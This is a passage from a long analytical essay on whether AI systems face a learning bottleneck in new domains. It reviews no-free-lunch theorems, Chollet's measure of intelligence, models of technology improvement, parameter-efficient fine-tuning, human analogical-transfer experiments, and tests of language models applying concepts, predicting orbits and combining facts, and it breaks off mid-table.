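The version without interactions does not meet the condition, because shuffling its results would almost always create interactions. That is why changing one setting at a time can beat other methods there. Igel and Toussaint report that classes closed under permutation are a negligible fraction of all possible classes, and that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to form one. The fraction isn't very convincing by itself, since real problems aren't drawn from a class picked at random. A better reason is that similar settings usually give similar results, a pattern that shuffling would destroy. For example, an oven at 201 degrees behaves much like one at 200.

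*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes a broader case, measuring the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that can output it. Almost all possible data of a given length are nearly random and have no short program. But such data are rare in practice, and the paper argues that real problems share a great deal of structure that suits neural networks. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) similarly gives more weight to problems that short programs can generate, and with that weighting some search methods beat others.

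So the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't show that AI must learn every domain from scratch, but the replies to it don't show that general learning will be fast. The engineer has already fixed 15 settings using structure that many problems share, namely physics and chemistry. Mathematics alone can't show whether the last five follow a pattern that one could learn in other factories, because that depends on how coatings behave.

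### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, took a more practical lesson from the theorem, which is that a learner has to make assumptions about its data. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. He argues that skill alone is a bad measure, because a developer can buy as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. In outline, each task contributes

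skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence, and Chollet averages this over the tasks, weighted by how much each one matters.

Priors are anything the system has before training that helps with the task. Chollet measures them as a fraction of the shortest program that solves the task. Specifying all 20 coating settings takes about 32 bits, if the recipe has no pattern that would allow a shorter description. The engineer's theory supplies 15 of the 20 settings, so the priors are 0.75.

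Experience is the relevant information the system receives during training, as a fraction of the same total. Chollet counts only information that is new to the learner at each step. The five missing settings amount to about eight bits, so experience has to supply the other 0.25.

Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution that would still be missing given both the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if the recipe that worked in training keeps working afterwards, and higher if the next batch of metal needs different treatment. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, and the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. But −0.1 turns out to be true as well. A learner that had kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got this right, though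 it would have stored information that seemed useless during training.

These quantities depend on shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general, so the formula is better for clarifying ideas than for measuring a real system. It does clarify an important ambiguity in the debate about sample efficiency, because Chollet measures experience by information rather than by the number of trials. An ideal learner that gets eight bits from 122 pass-or-fail trials has the same amount of experience as one that gets them from eight halving tests, but the factory has to pay for 114 more runs. The learning algorithm Forethought hopes for would waste less of the information in each trial, but it could not increase how much information a trial provides.

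### Why technologies with more interactions improve more slowly

In the coating example, the factory needs one process that works. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models how quickly a technology gets cheaper once it works. In the model, a technology has *n* parts, each with a cost, and changing one part affects the costs of *d* parts, including itself. At each attempt, an inventor picks a part at random and draws new random costs for the *d* parts it affects. The inventor keeps the change only if the new costs add up to less than the old ones.

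The simplest case is a single part with a cost *c* between 0 and 1. Each attempt draws a new cost, with every value in that range equally likely, which replaces the old one only if it is lower. The chance of that is *c*, and a successful draw halves the cost on average, so the expected improvement per attempt is *c* × *c*/2 = *c*²/2. Improvements become rarer and smaller as the cost falls, and after many attempts the cost is roughly proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of attempts.

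If *d* parts change together, their new costs must all be low at the same time. With two parts, this is like hitting one corner of a square with a randomly thrown dart, and with three, one corner of a cube. The chance of success is proportional to the *d*th power of *c*. The size of a typical improvement is also proportional to *c*, so the cost eventually falls in proportion to one over the *d*th root of *t*. To halve the cost, inventors have to double the total number of attempts if *d* is 1, but multiply it by eight if *d* is 3 and by 32 if *d* is 5.

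The full model adds a quantity, γ, for how hard it is to improve an individual part, and replaces the *d*th root with the γ*d*th root. If γ*d* is 3, costs fall by about 20% each time the number of attempts doubles, a common figure in industrial records that use cumulative production as a stand-in for attempts. The number of parts, *n*, does not affect the long-run rate, so interactions matter more than size, as with the coating line.

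In real technologies, parts differ in how many others they affect, so the part that is slowest to improve sets the long-run pace. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part technology in which improving one part always meant changing at least four parts together, while every other part could be improved by changing fewer. That part came to dominate the technology's total cost, which stayed flat for long periods and then fell suddenly.

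Suppose AI could make 100 times as many attempts as people have made so far. With γ equal to 1, costs would fall by a factor of 100 if the parts were independent, but only by a factor of about 4.6 if *d* were 3 and 2.5 if *d* were 5. Costs in the model keep falling forever, but more and more slowly, so this resembles the rate version of the bottleneck hypothesis more than the stall version.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the model's inventor knows nothing and chooses at random. McNerney and colleagues point out that an intelligent designer who draws on science and earlier designs should do better, and a well-read AI system is such a designer. They also suggest reducing the connections between parts, which would improve the rate itself.

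Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, tested the prediction on 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. They had no direct count of interactions, so they took the 100 most-cited patents for each technology and counted six words that inventors tend to use when describing an interaction, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Aircraft and electric power transmission had some of the highest counts, and CT and MRI scanners some of the lowest. Technologies with fewer of these words in their patents tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count.

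That correlation accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates, and patents in a slow-moving field may mention failures and disadvantages because the field is difficult for some other reason. But Basnet and Magee give a plausible physical explanation for the pattern, taken from the engineer Daniel Whitney. Computer chips process information at very low power, so designers can keep one component from disturbing the next. Engines and other power machinery can't isolate their parts like this, and their side effects are about as powerful as the effects the designer wants. If this explanation is right, fast progress in chips is weak evidence that AI will bring similar progress to machinery.

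### Adapting a model by changing a few numbers

In these examples, someone starts with general knowledge and searches for the missing details. A pretrained language model also starts with general knowledge, and researchers have found that surprisingly little of the model has to change before it can do a new task.

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) studied models such as RoBERTa, which has hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. They froze these and trained only a short list of new numbers, which a fixed random formula spread across the network. They looked for the shortest list that reached 90% of the score from training all the parameters. For judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the larger RoBERTa model needed about 200 numbers. The list needed got shorter with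 more pretraining, even though the model hadn't yet trained on the tasks, and larger models tended to need shorter lists.

This is evidence against the rate version, at least for tasks about sentences, because more general knowledge left less to learn about each new task. The 90% threshold is low, though. If full training gets 85% of answers right, 76.5% is enough to meet the threshold, and guessing on a yes-or-no question already gets about 50%. The model also still had about 3,700 labelled examples from which to learn those 200 numbers.

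Later researchers mostly used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model and adds a small correction to each of its large tables of numbers. The correction is the product of two thin tables. At rank 1, the smallest setting, correcting a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers takes 8,000 new numbers instead of 16 million. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) showed in experiments that rank 1 worked as well as changing the whole model for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reviews similar results, including a small model whose reasoning improved substantially with about $9 of training.

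Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took this much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and raised the score of a model with more than seven billion parameters from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On six mathematics tests, including harder ones, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the average improvement from full training.

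But learning the 13 numbers took 90,000 scored attempts, because Morris and colleagues had the model go through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem every time. The numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so the model made more than 400 attempts for every bit it stored. The search is also long relative to the answer in the coating problem, where finding five settings, or eight bits, can take 122 trials.

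Thinking Machines Lab explains the small corrections by how little each attempt teaches the model. An attempt may run to thousands of words, but it is scored only as right or wrong, which gives at most one bit of information. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. That gave it at most about 320,000 bits to store, and even a rank-1 correction had about three million numbers to store them in. So a small correction can be enough even when the task is hard to learn, because the feedback carries so little information.

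The feedback can also vanish. Thinking Machines Lab's algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If all 32 attempts fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from them. A new job that the model never gets right by chance is like the coating problem with one working combination, but it may have far more than 243 options.

Having few parameters does reduce the experience needed in one sense. A model with only a few numbers to adjust has less room to memorise its training problems, so success on them is better evidence that it will succeed on others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the 13-parameter method's tiny corrections to obtain guarantees about accuracy on new problems. A textbook formula shows the idea. If a correction takes *b* bits and the model trains on *m*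 problems, then with 95% confidence its accuracy on new problems is at most √((*b* ln 2 + ln 20) / 2*m*) lower than on the training problems. For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, this is about 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 correction of three million 16-bit numbers, the formula gives 4,700 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. However, such a guarantee covers only new problems from the same source, so it would not help a model that moved from school mathematics to coating metal.

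Morris and colleagues also suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and mainly learned a different style, such as writing longer answers. Consistent with this, Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. In other runs, the same Qwen model scored 88% on GSM8K without any training, so some of the jump from 76% may reflect the test conditions rather than better mathematics. If the explanation is right, these experiments show that a small change to a model can bring out knowledge it already has, whereas the bottleneck hypothesis is about details the model doesn't have.

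### One method or many

How much solving one problem helps with the next may depend on what general intelligence is. It could be compact, a single learning method that works well on most real problems, or composite, a large collection of methods that each suit a particular kind of problem. Chollet finds both ideas early in the history of AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, pictured the mind as a collection of specialised programs, while Alan Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

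After brain damage, some people can no longer recognise faces but can still recognise other objects. This suggests that the brain has special machinery for faces, which offers some support for the composite view. But Chollet argues that evolution can write very little information into genes, and only about things that stay the same for a long time, so people must learn most of their skills during their lives. He thinks both views are probably wrong in their pure form. He proposes that people start with a few assumptions about objects, other agents, small numbers and space, which make some kinds of learning very efficient.

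One general method could also build a special method for each domain. Improving the general method would then leave existing skills unchanged but make the next skill quicker to learn. AlphaZero, with its separate networks for chess and Go, fits this description.

If intelligence is compact, an improvement researchers make in one domain should help in all the others. The practice time per domain, *T*, would then shrink everywhere, as in the delay version, or there might be no noticeable bottleneck. If intelligence is composite, as in the rate version, developers have to build the special methods one after another, and progress in one does little for the rest.

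If one general method builds the special ones, the delay version could turn into the rate version. *T* would fall as the general method improved, until the learner used all the information in every trial. After that, only better prior knowledge or more informative tests could reduce the number of trials. Without either, no learner could average fewer than 122 trials to find the one working coating, and a poor learner might take thousands.

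Neither view of intelligence implies the stall version, which depends more on the problems themselves. Suppose the factory's supplier changes the alloy every 90 days, and after each change only one new combination works. At one trial a day, the engineer would find it before the next change only 37% of the time, however intelligent they were. With ten ovens, they would always find it within 25 days. A company can buy more ovens, but a government that wants to compare pension systems can't run ten copies of the country, and it may wait decades for the results of a single trial.

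## Experiments on people: does abstract knowledge carry over to new problems?

Mathematics doesn't settle how much solving one problem helps with the next, but psychologists have tested this on people, who are the natural case to study because they can learn almost any trade. Applying knowledge takes at least two steps: noticing that something you know is relevant, and working out what it implies for the case at hand. In the experiments, people often fail at the first step.

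### The general and the tumour

The best-known experiments use a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't operate on. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects thought of this, and he had prompted both.

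Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first gave students a story with the same solution as the tumour problem. In the story, a general wants to capture a dictator's fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it "like spokes on a wheel", but the dictator has mined them all so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the mines. The general sends small groups down different roads, and they reach the fortress at the same time. Some students also got a hint that an earlier story might help with the tumour problem.

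| Experiment | What students had | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | No story | 0 of 10 |
| | Fortress story and hint | 10 of 10 |
| Written booklets | No story | 8% of 50 |
| | Fortress story and hint | 76% of 47 |
| | Parade story and hint | 49% of 45 |
| Three memorised stories | No hint | 20% of 15 |
| | Hint | 92% of 12 |
| One memorised story | Before the hint | 41% of 17 |
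| | After the hint (total) | 76% of 17 |

The experiment with three memorised stories is the most informative. Two of the stories were irrelevant, and the students believed they were taking a memory test. Students with and without the hint remembered the fortress story equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. But of the 15 students without the hint, 12 said they hadn't thought of using any of the stories. The other three found the solution, but two of them gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't considered the stories either. So perhaps one student in 15 noticed the connection unaided.

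The hint told the students only that one of the three stories might be useful, not which one or how the general's problem resembled the doctor's. Nearly all the students could work out the rest. They already had the knowledge and could use it, but had not noticed that it was relevant until they got the hint.

Working on the problem first didn't help students notice that the story applied to it. Gick and Holyoak had 20 other students work on the tumour problem for ten minutes, memorise the fortress story, and then return to the problem. Only 35% then found the solution without a hint, about the same as when the story came first. Pedone (2001) puts the typical rates across this experiment and a later series at about 10% with no story and 30% with a story, with another 50% succeeding after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that the hint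 made students significantly more likely to solve the problem.

Even with a hint, success depended on how closely the two problems matched. In the parade story, the dictator wants a parade that the whole country can see at once, and the general sends his troops down the roads as before. The solution is the same, but nothing has to be overcome or spared, and the success rate fell from 76% to 49%. In another experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army, only nine thought of dividing the rays, although the instructions had told them to look for hints in the first problem. Gick and Holyoak point out that these students had usually proposed several other plans for the general, so the useful one was harder to pick out.

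The story also made students less likely to suggest other solutions. In the booklet experiment, 28% of students without the story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, but only 2% did after reading about the fortress. This did no harm here because the story suggested a good solution. If it had suggested a bad one, students might have been like an engineer who fixes one coating setting at the wrong value and then adjusts only the others.

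These experiments used one target problem and a few stories from a very different field, and a memory test may encourage people to store a story's wording rather than its point. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), beginners in statistics, programming and word processing often use one example to solve another problem in the same subject. They do this much less often when the example and the problem come from different fields and look unalike.

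### Stating the principle

Gick and Holyoak (1983) tested ways to help students connect a single story to a new problem. Some students read a statement of the principle behind the general's plan, some summarised the story, and others saw a diagram. None of these aids helped much. Giving students two stories with the same solution did help, because comparing them led many students to work out the principle for themselves.

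Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparing two examples the best-established way to get people to apply a solution in a new setting. The examples differ in most of their details, so what they share stands out. Someone who has read about a general and a firefighter who both approach from many sides can ignore the soldiers and the hoses.

These results complicate the choice between teaching abstract rules and teaching concrete cases, because students used an abstraction more readily when they had built it from cases than when they were given it. The failure of the stated principle matters more for the bottleneck hypothesis than the failure of the single story, since textbooks supply stated principles. But students in these experiments read the principle once, whereas a physics student practises with a law for months.

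### What physicists see in a problem

*Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) compared eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics with eight advanced doctoral students in physics. Each student grouped 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without working out the answers.

The undergraduates mostly sorted the problems by what they described. All eight put two problems about rotating discs together, and seven paired two problems about blocks on slopes. The doctoral students sorted by physical law. Six of the eight doctoral students paired two problems that looked nothing alike but could both be solved with the conservation of energy, and six paired two others that called for Newton's second law, which relates force, mass and acceleration. The doctoral students also took longer at first,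 about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems that combined similar objects with different laws. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. A student who had taken one mechanics course grouped the problems by their objects, and put two under "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although solving them required the conservation of momentum. A fourth-year physics student used the laws, but split problems about forces into separate groups depending on whether they involved, for example, springs. A physics professor sorted all but one of the problems as Chi and colleagues expected.

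The samples were tiny, and the second study rests largely on individual cases. Still, the undergraduates had already learned the laws but, like the students who had memorised the fortress story, did not recognise which piece of knowledge a problem called for. The difference between them and the doctoral students suggests that people can learn to recognise this, at least within one subject and with years of study. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that even experts, who mostly judged problems by the underlying physics, did clearly worse when two problems looked alike on the surface.

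More practice does not always produce this understanding. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied students who estimated that they had solved between 300 and 2,900 physics problems, about 1,500 on average. The students had little trouble with formulas and mathematics, but still had many well-known misconceptions about basic mechanics. A typical misconception in mechanics is that an object needs a constant force to keep moving. Students who had solved more problems did not understand the concepts much better.

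Every student had solved at least 300 problems, so the study can't show that the first 300 were useless. Students also weren't assigned to do more or fewer exercises, so weaker students may have done extra ones to catch up. But the result is a reason to be cautious about the formula *N* × *T* / *k*, which treats practice as a quantity of time. A student who can get the right answer by matching a formula to the wording of a problem gets little feedback about whether they understand the problem, and doing more problems of the same kind would not fix this.

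### Can people train general ability?

The knowledge discussed so far has been a particular solution or law. A more ambitious idea is to train an ability that many tasks require, such as working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. If this worked, practising memory games, chess or the violin could also make someone better at mathematics.

Whether that would count as far transfer depends on what one compares. Barnett and Ceci (2002) consider how much the new setting differs from the old one in subject matter, place, time, purpose, social setting and medium. They also consider what the person learned, how they must show it, and whether they have to recall the knowledge themselves or only carry it out. By this standard the fortress experiments were a fairly easy test. The subject changed, but the students went on to the tumour problem within minutes, usually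 in the same place, and read both problems on paper. With other students, a six-minute gap combined with a change of context eliminated the transfer.

Trials of cognitive training usually report an effect size, *g*, which is how much more the trained group improved than the control group, divided by the usual spread of scores. An effect of 0.2 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. An active control group does some other demanding activity, so that both groups have reason to expect an improvement.

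Sala (2017) reviewed trials of working-memory training in children aged 3 to 16. The children improved by 0.46 standard deviations on tasks related to the training, but by only 0.12 on less related skills such as reasoning, mathematics and literacy, and better-designed trials found smaller effects. *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a later analysis of 2,375 children, found that the more closely a memory task resembled the training, the more the children improved on it. The training had almost no effect on intelligence or schoolwork, especially in trials with active controls.

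Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) provide the broadest evidence in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, which combines earlier meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 people. For working-memory training, the average effect size on other memory tasks was 0.30. It fell to 0.19 when they used only trials with active controls and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. With the same precautions, the overall effect of working-memory training, chess, music, video games and games that involve exercise on distant skills was zero. They found no sign that one programme or age group did better than another.

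Small trials explain some of the early enthusiasm. The typical trial had about 20 people per group, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.8 or 0.9. Sala and colleagues calculate that detecting a more realistic effect of 0.3 would take about 175 per group, and almost no trial had that many. So when a small trial reports a significant gain, the gain is likely to be overestimated.

Researchers still dispute some of these findings. For music training, the estimated effect depends on which outcomes are classed as near or far transfer, and classing them differently gives an effect of about 0.23 from the same data. Comparisons of active and passive control groups have also found little difference, so placebo effects may not explain why the better trials find smaller effects.

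Sala and colleagues conclude that the lack of generalisation is a constant of human cognition, which goes further than their data. The trials mostly tested people immediately after a short course, using tests of ability and school subjects. They did not follow people who had learned several trades to see whether they learned the next one faster. Sala and colleagues also expect transfer between subjects that share content, such as from analytic geometry to calculus. So the evidence is strong against the idea that training improves general mental ability, but much weaker against the idea that experience in some jobs helps people learn others faster.

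### Why poor transfer has not stopped people

If general intelligence required people to apply everything they know wherever it is relevant, people would not have it, yet science and industry have advanced. Cushen (2012), whose thesis is also called *Analogical Problem Solving*, contrasts the widespread belief that distant analogies drive creative work with how rarely people use them spontaneously in the laboratory. Distant analogies could drive creative work even if people rarely use them spontaneously, because a single physicist who notices one can publish it, and then nobody else has to notice it.

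Most people also avoid the need for far transfer. They specialise, so most problems they meet resemble ones they have seen before. They also learn from someone who already does the work, as apprentices do and as physicists did when they built early lasers. A teacher can supply the hint that Gick and Holyoak's students needed by pointing out which part of a trainee's knowledge matters for the task.

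A civilisation can keep progressing even if its people rarely carry knowledge between distant fields, as long as they can practise in each field. This counts against the stall version of the bottleneck hypothesis, or at least against arguments for it that start from poor transfer. It does not rule out a stall where practice is unavailable, for example because trials take decades.

The rate version gets more support. People's skills stay close to what they have practised, and nobody has found an exercise that reliably improves ability in every domain. But even if AI systems shared this limitation, it would hold them back less. Every new surgeon has to train for years, whereas a model that had learned surgery could be copied, so its developer would have to train it only once per domain instead of once per worker.

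In people, the training trials are mild evidence against the delay version, in which the practice time *T* falls from one domain to the next. However, people do differ in how quickly they learn, and Sala and colleagues argue that some excel in several fields because they acquire each skill faster, not because they transfer skill between fields. The difference between having a skill and learning quickly is close to the difference between a trained model and a learning algorithm. Working-memory training was an attempt to improve the human equivalent of the algorithm through practice, and it failed. AI developers can instead rewrite the algorithm directly, as Forethought proposes, so human limits on transfer can't show how far *T* would fall for AI.

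The hint experiments are also weaker evidence for a bottleneck in AI than they seem. Gick and Holyoak suspect that students who got the hint simply tried each of the three stories in turn. They add that this would be impractical in everyday life, where almost anything in a person's memory might be relevant. A computer could work through a far longer list, so extra computing power might make up for failing to notice a connection. This would work best where the computer can check each idea quickly, unlike in the coating factory, where every check takes a day.

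The tumour problem is also easier than most practical work in one respect, because a single idea solves it. A real clinic would still have to choose the dose, angles and timing. Gick and Holyoak note that the standard treatment moves one source around the patient, or the patient around the source, which works because the effects of radiation add up over time. The general's troops had to arrive together, so a doctor who copied that detail would have bought several machines when only one was needed.

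## Experiments on AI models: stating knowledge and using it

Gick and Holyoak's students remembered the fortress story but rarely thought to apply it. Language models can recite far more than any student, and researchers have tested whether they can also use what they recite. Models change so fast that a result from early 2025 may describe systems few people still use, so the date of each test matters almost as much as the score.

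### Defining a concept and applying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts, such as the haiku, the sunk cost fallacy and the zero-sum game. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether something was an example of it, write new examples that met extra conditions, and edit existing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

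The models got about 28% of the judgements wrong, as well as 40% of the new examples and 40% of the edits. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When asked whether they rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages, because they think no person who could give the definition would make such mistakes.

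Their published rate for the judgements is 0.55 rather than 0.28 because they doubled the error rate. Guessing would be right half the time, so doubling makes a rate of 1 mean no better than chance. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that this inflates the results, and halves all three rates to undo it. But only the judgement rate had been doubled, and the two 40% figures were already plain error rates.

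The post's other objections are stronger. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, and many people memorise definitions they can't apply. Kim and Pak's physics students are evidence of this, since they still had basic misconceptions after some 1,500 problems. Some of the tasks would also be hard for a person who knew the definition well. One is to construct a game with nine possible outcomes, all the payoffs different, in which a set number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would help one player without hurting the other. For psychological biases, the examples came from 40 Reddit posts, and the hired psychologists settled the right answers by majority vote.

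Another of their tests doesn't need human graders. A model writes an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judges its own work in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so only 1.5% of the time. So this failure had almost disappeared in some models by mid-2025.

Consistency doesn't guarantee understanding, though. When models wrote, answered and graded their own exam questions, o3-mini gave an unexpected grade 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. These rates are hard to interpret because the models also had to write some slightly wrong answers on purpose, and if one of those was accidentally right, marking it correct counted as a failure.

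*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026) reports a similar test of newer models. The test uses puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet created in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues added five tests of the same rule, in which the model had to write the rule as a program, tell correct pairs from faulty ones, make up a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

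Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87.6% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five further tests on only 37.6%. Across the five models, the drop ranged from 25 to 52 percentage points. Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest ordinary puzzles, 63.4%, but passed all the further tests on 38.6%, about the same as Claude. A model's score on the ordinary puzzles is therefore a poor guide to how flexibly it can use a rule.

Much of the drop comes from requiring five successes. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models were also inconsistent. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups.

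To separate these effects, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Running five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while repeating one kind of test five times did so in 20.2%. Most failures on these puzzles therefore look like ordinary unreliability, and only about five percentage points come from switching between different uses of the rule.

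The pattern also differs from the 2025 one. Writing the rule as a program was among the hardest tests, so the newer models often correctly applied a rule they couldn't state in general form. This is partly because the program had to work on about 300 grids, while the ordinary puzzle has a single answer.

Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 puzzles that no model could have seen. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the puzzles. At least one team member other than the puzzle's writer had solved each one in the ordinary way, but nobody measured how people do on all five tests. Most of the models ran at a low reasoning setting and might have done better at a higher one. The gap between one use of a rule and another persisted into 2026, but these tests can't show how large it is for a model at its highest reasoning setting.

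### Predicting orbits without finding the law

Puzzles like these make it clear that there is a rule to find. A model can learn to predict well without finding the underlying rule, as Johannes Kepler did when he worked out that planets move in ellipses. Newton later found the force that produces the ellipses, and his law could be used to solve many problems that Kepler's ellipses could not.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would take the same step. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together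 and divided by the square of the distance between them.

The force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and it returned five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is one of the masses, so distance had no effect. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned a patchwork of shortcuts for predicting positions instead of a single law.

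The same researchers found something similar with the board game Othello. Models that had learned to predict moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The models had learned only as much about the board as they needed to choose a legal move, because their training rewarded nothing else.

The transformer may have failed with orbits partly for the simpler reason that it wasn't given the planets' masses. A planet's own mass has almost no influence on its orbit, so the transformer could hardly have worked out the mass from a list of positions. The comparison model that did recover Newton's law was given the masses. Missing masses can't explain the whole failure, however, because three of the five formulas left out distance, which the transformer could have worked out from the positions. The search program will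 also return some formula even if the predictions are mostly noise. The odd formulas are therefore good evidence that the transformer hadn't learned Newton's law, but weak evidence that it had learned five strange laws instead.

The failure may also be specific to transformers. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a different kind of network, modified for the purpose, recovered Newton's law from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the transformer did not.

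A language model doesn't have to rediscover gravity, because its training data includes Newton's law many times. The experiment matters more for work that nobody has explained in writing. Forethought proposes recording people at work. A model trained on those recordings could learn to predict a machinist's next movement without learning why the machinist makes it, and then fail when the material changes.

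Newer language models are better at finding explanations. *DiscoverPhysics* (May 2026), a physics benchmark, scores a model's explanation and its numerical error separately. GPT-5.4 passed 0.9% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4%. With five attempts at each problem, Claude passed half. Better predictions did not always come with better explanations. GPT-5.5's numerical error was about a fifth of Claude's, but its explanations scored 0.59 to Claude's 0.61, a difference within the margin of error.

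### Combining facts that a model learned separately

A model that has the right general knowledge may still have to combine several pieces of it to solve a problem. For example, someone who knows that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that radon has atomic number 86 can name the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death. A model can do this by writing down Tesla's age and then using it to find the element. Researchers often forbid this to see whether the model can combine the facts without writing anything down first.

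A model can sometimes answer such questions by a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because that name often appears near hers in its training text. They therefore left out questions where the name in the question and the answer might have appeared together in training text.

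In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and Korbak (2024) ruled out such shortcuts by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts they had learned separately. They could combine two facts if one was real, or if both had appeared together in training or in the question.

Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, apparently from January 2026, tested newer models on real facts. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. The ability has improved, but not with every new model, as Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

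This is a small handicap for most work, because a model can normally write down its steps, and a company can put its own documents into the prompt. It matters more if a company trains new knowledge into a model and expects the model to connect that knowledge with everything else it has learned. The model then has to retrieve the relevant fact before it can write it down, which is the step where Gick and Holyoak's students failed.

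### Combining known rules

Facts can be combined one after another, but the details of a practical problem usually all apply at once. *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, October 2026) tests this with puzzles similar to Sudoku. Each puzzle is a six-by-six grid in which every row and column must contain the numbers 1 to 6. Each also has two to four other rules, drawn from a pool of 49.

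Suppose a model has practised with rules A, B and C together, with A and D, and with B and D. A puzzle with A, B and D is an unseen combination, although the model has seen each pair of rules together. An unseen rule instance is harder. For example, one kind of rule links two rows by a fixed number. Adding that number to each entry in one row gives the entry in the same column of the other, starting again at 1 after 6. If rows 1 and 6 are linked with the number 3, and row 1 reads 2 5 1 6 3 4, row 6 must read 5 2 4 3 6 1. In training, the model has seen rows 1 and 6 linked with the numbers 1 and 2, and other rows linked with 3, but never rows 1 and 6 linked with 3.

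Gangloff and Hůla trained three versions of a very small model with about a million parameters. The first received only the puzzle. The second also received a symbolic description of the extra rules, and the third received two solved puzzles that followed the same rules. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each version solved completely.

| Test puzzles | Puzzle only | With description | With solved examples |
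|---|---|---|---|
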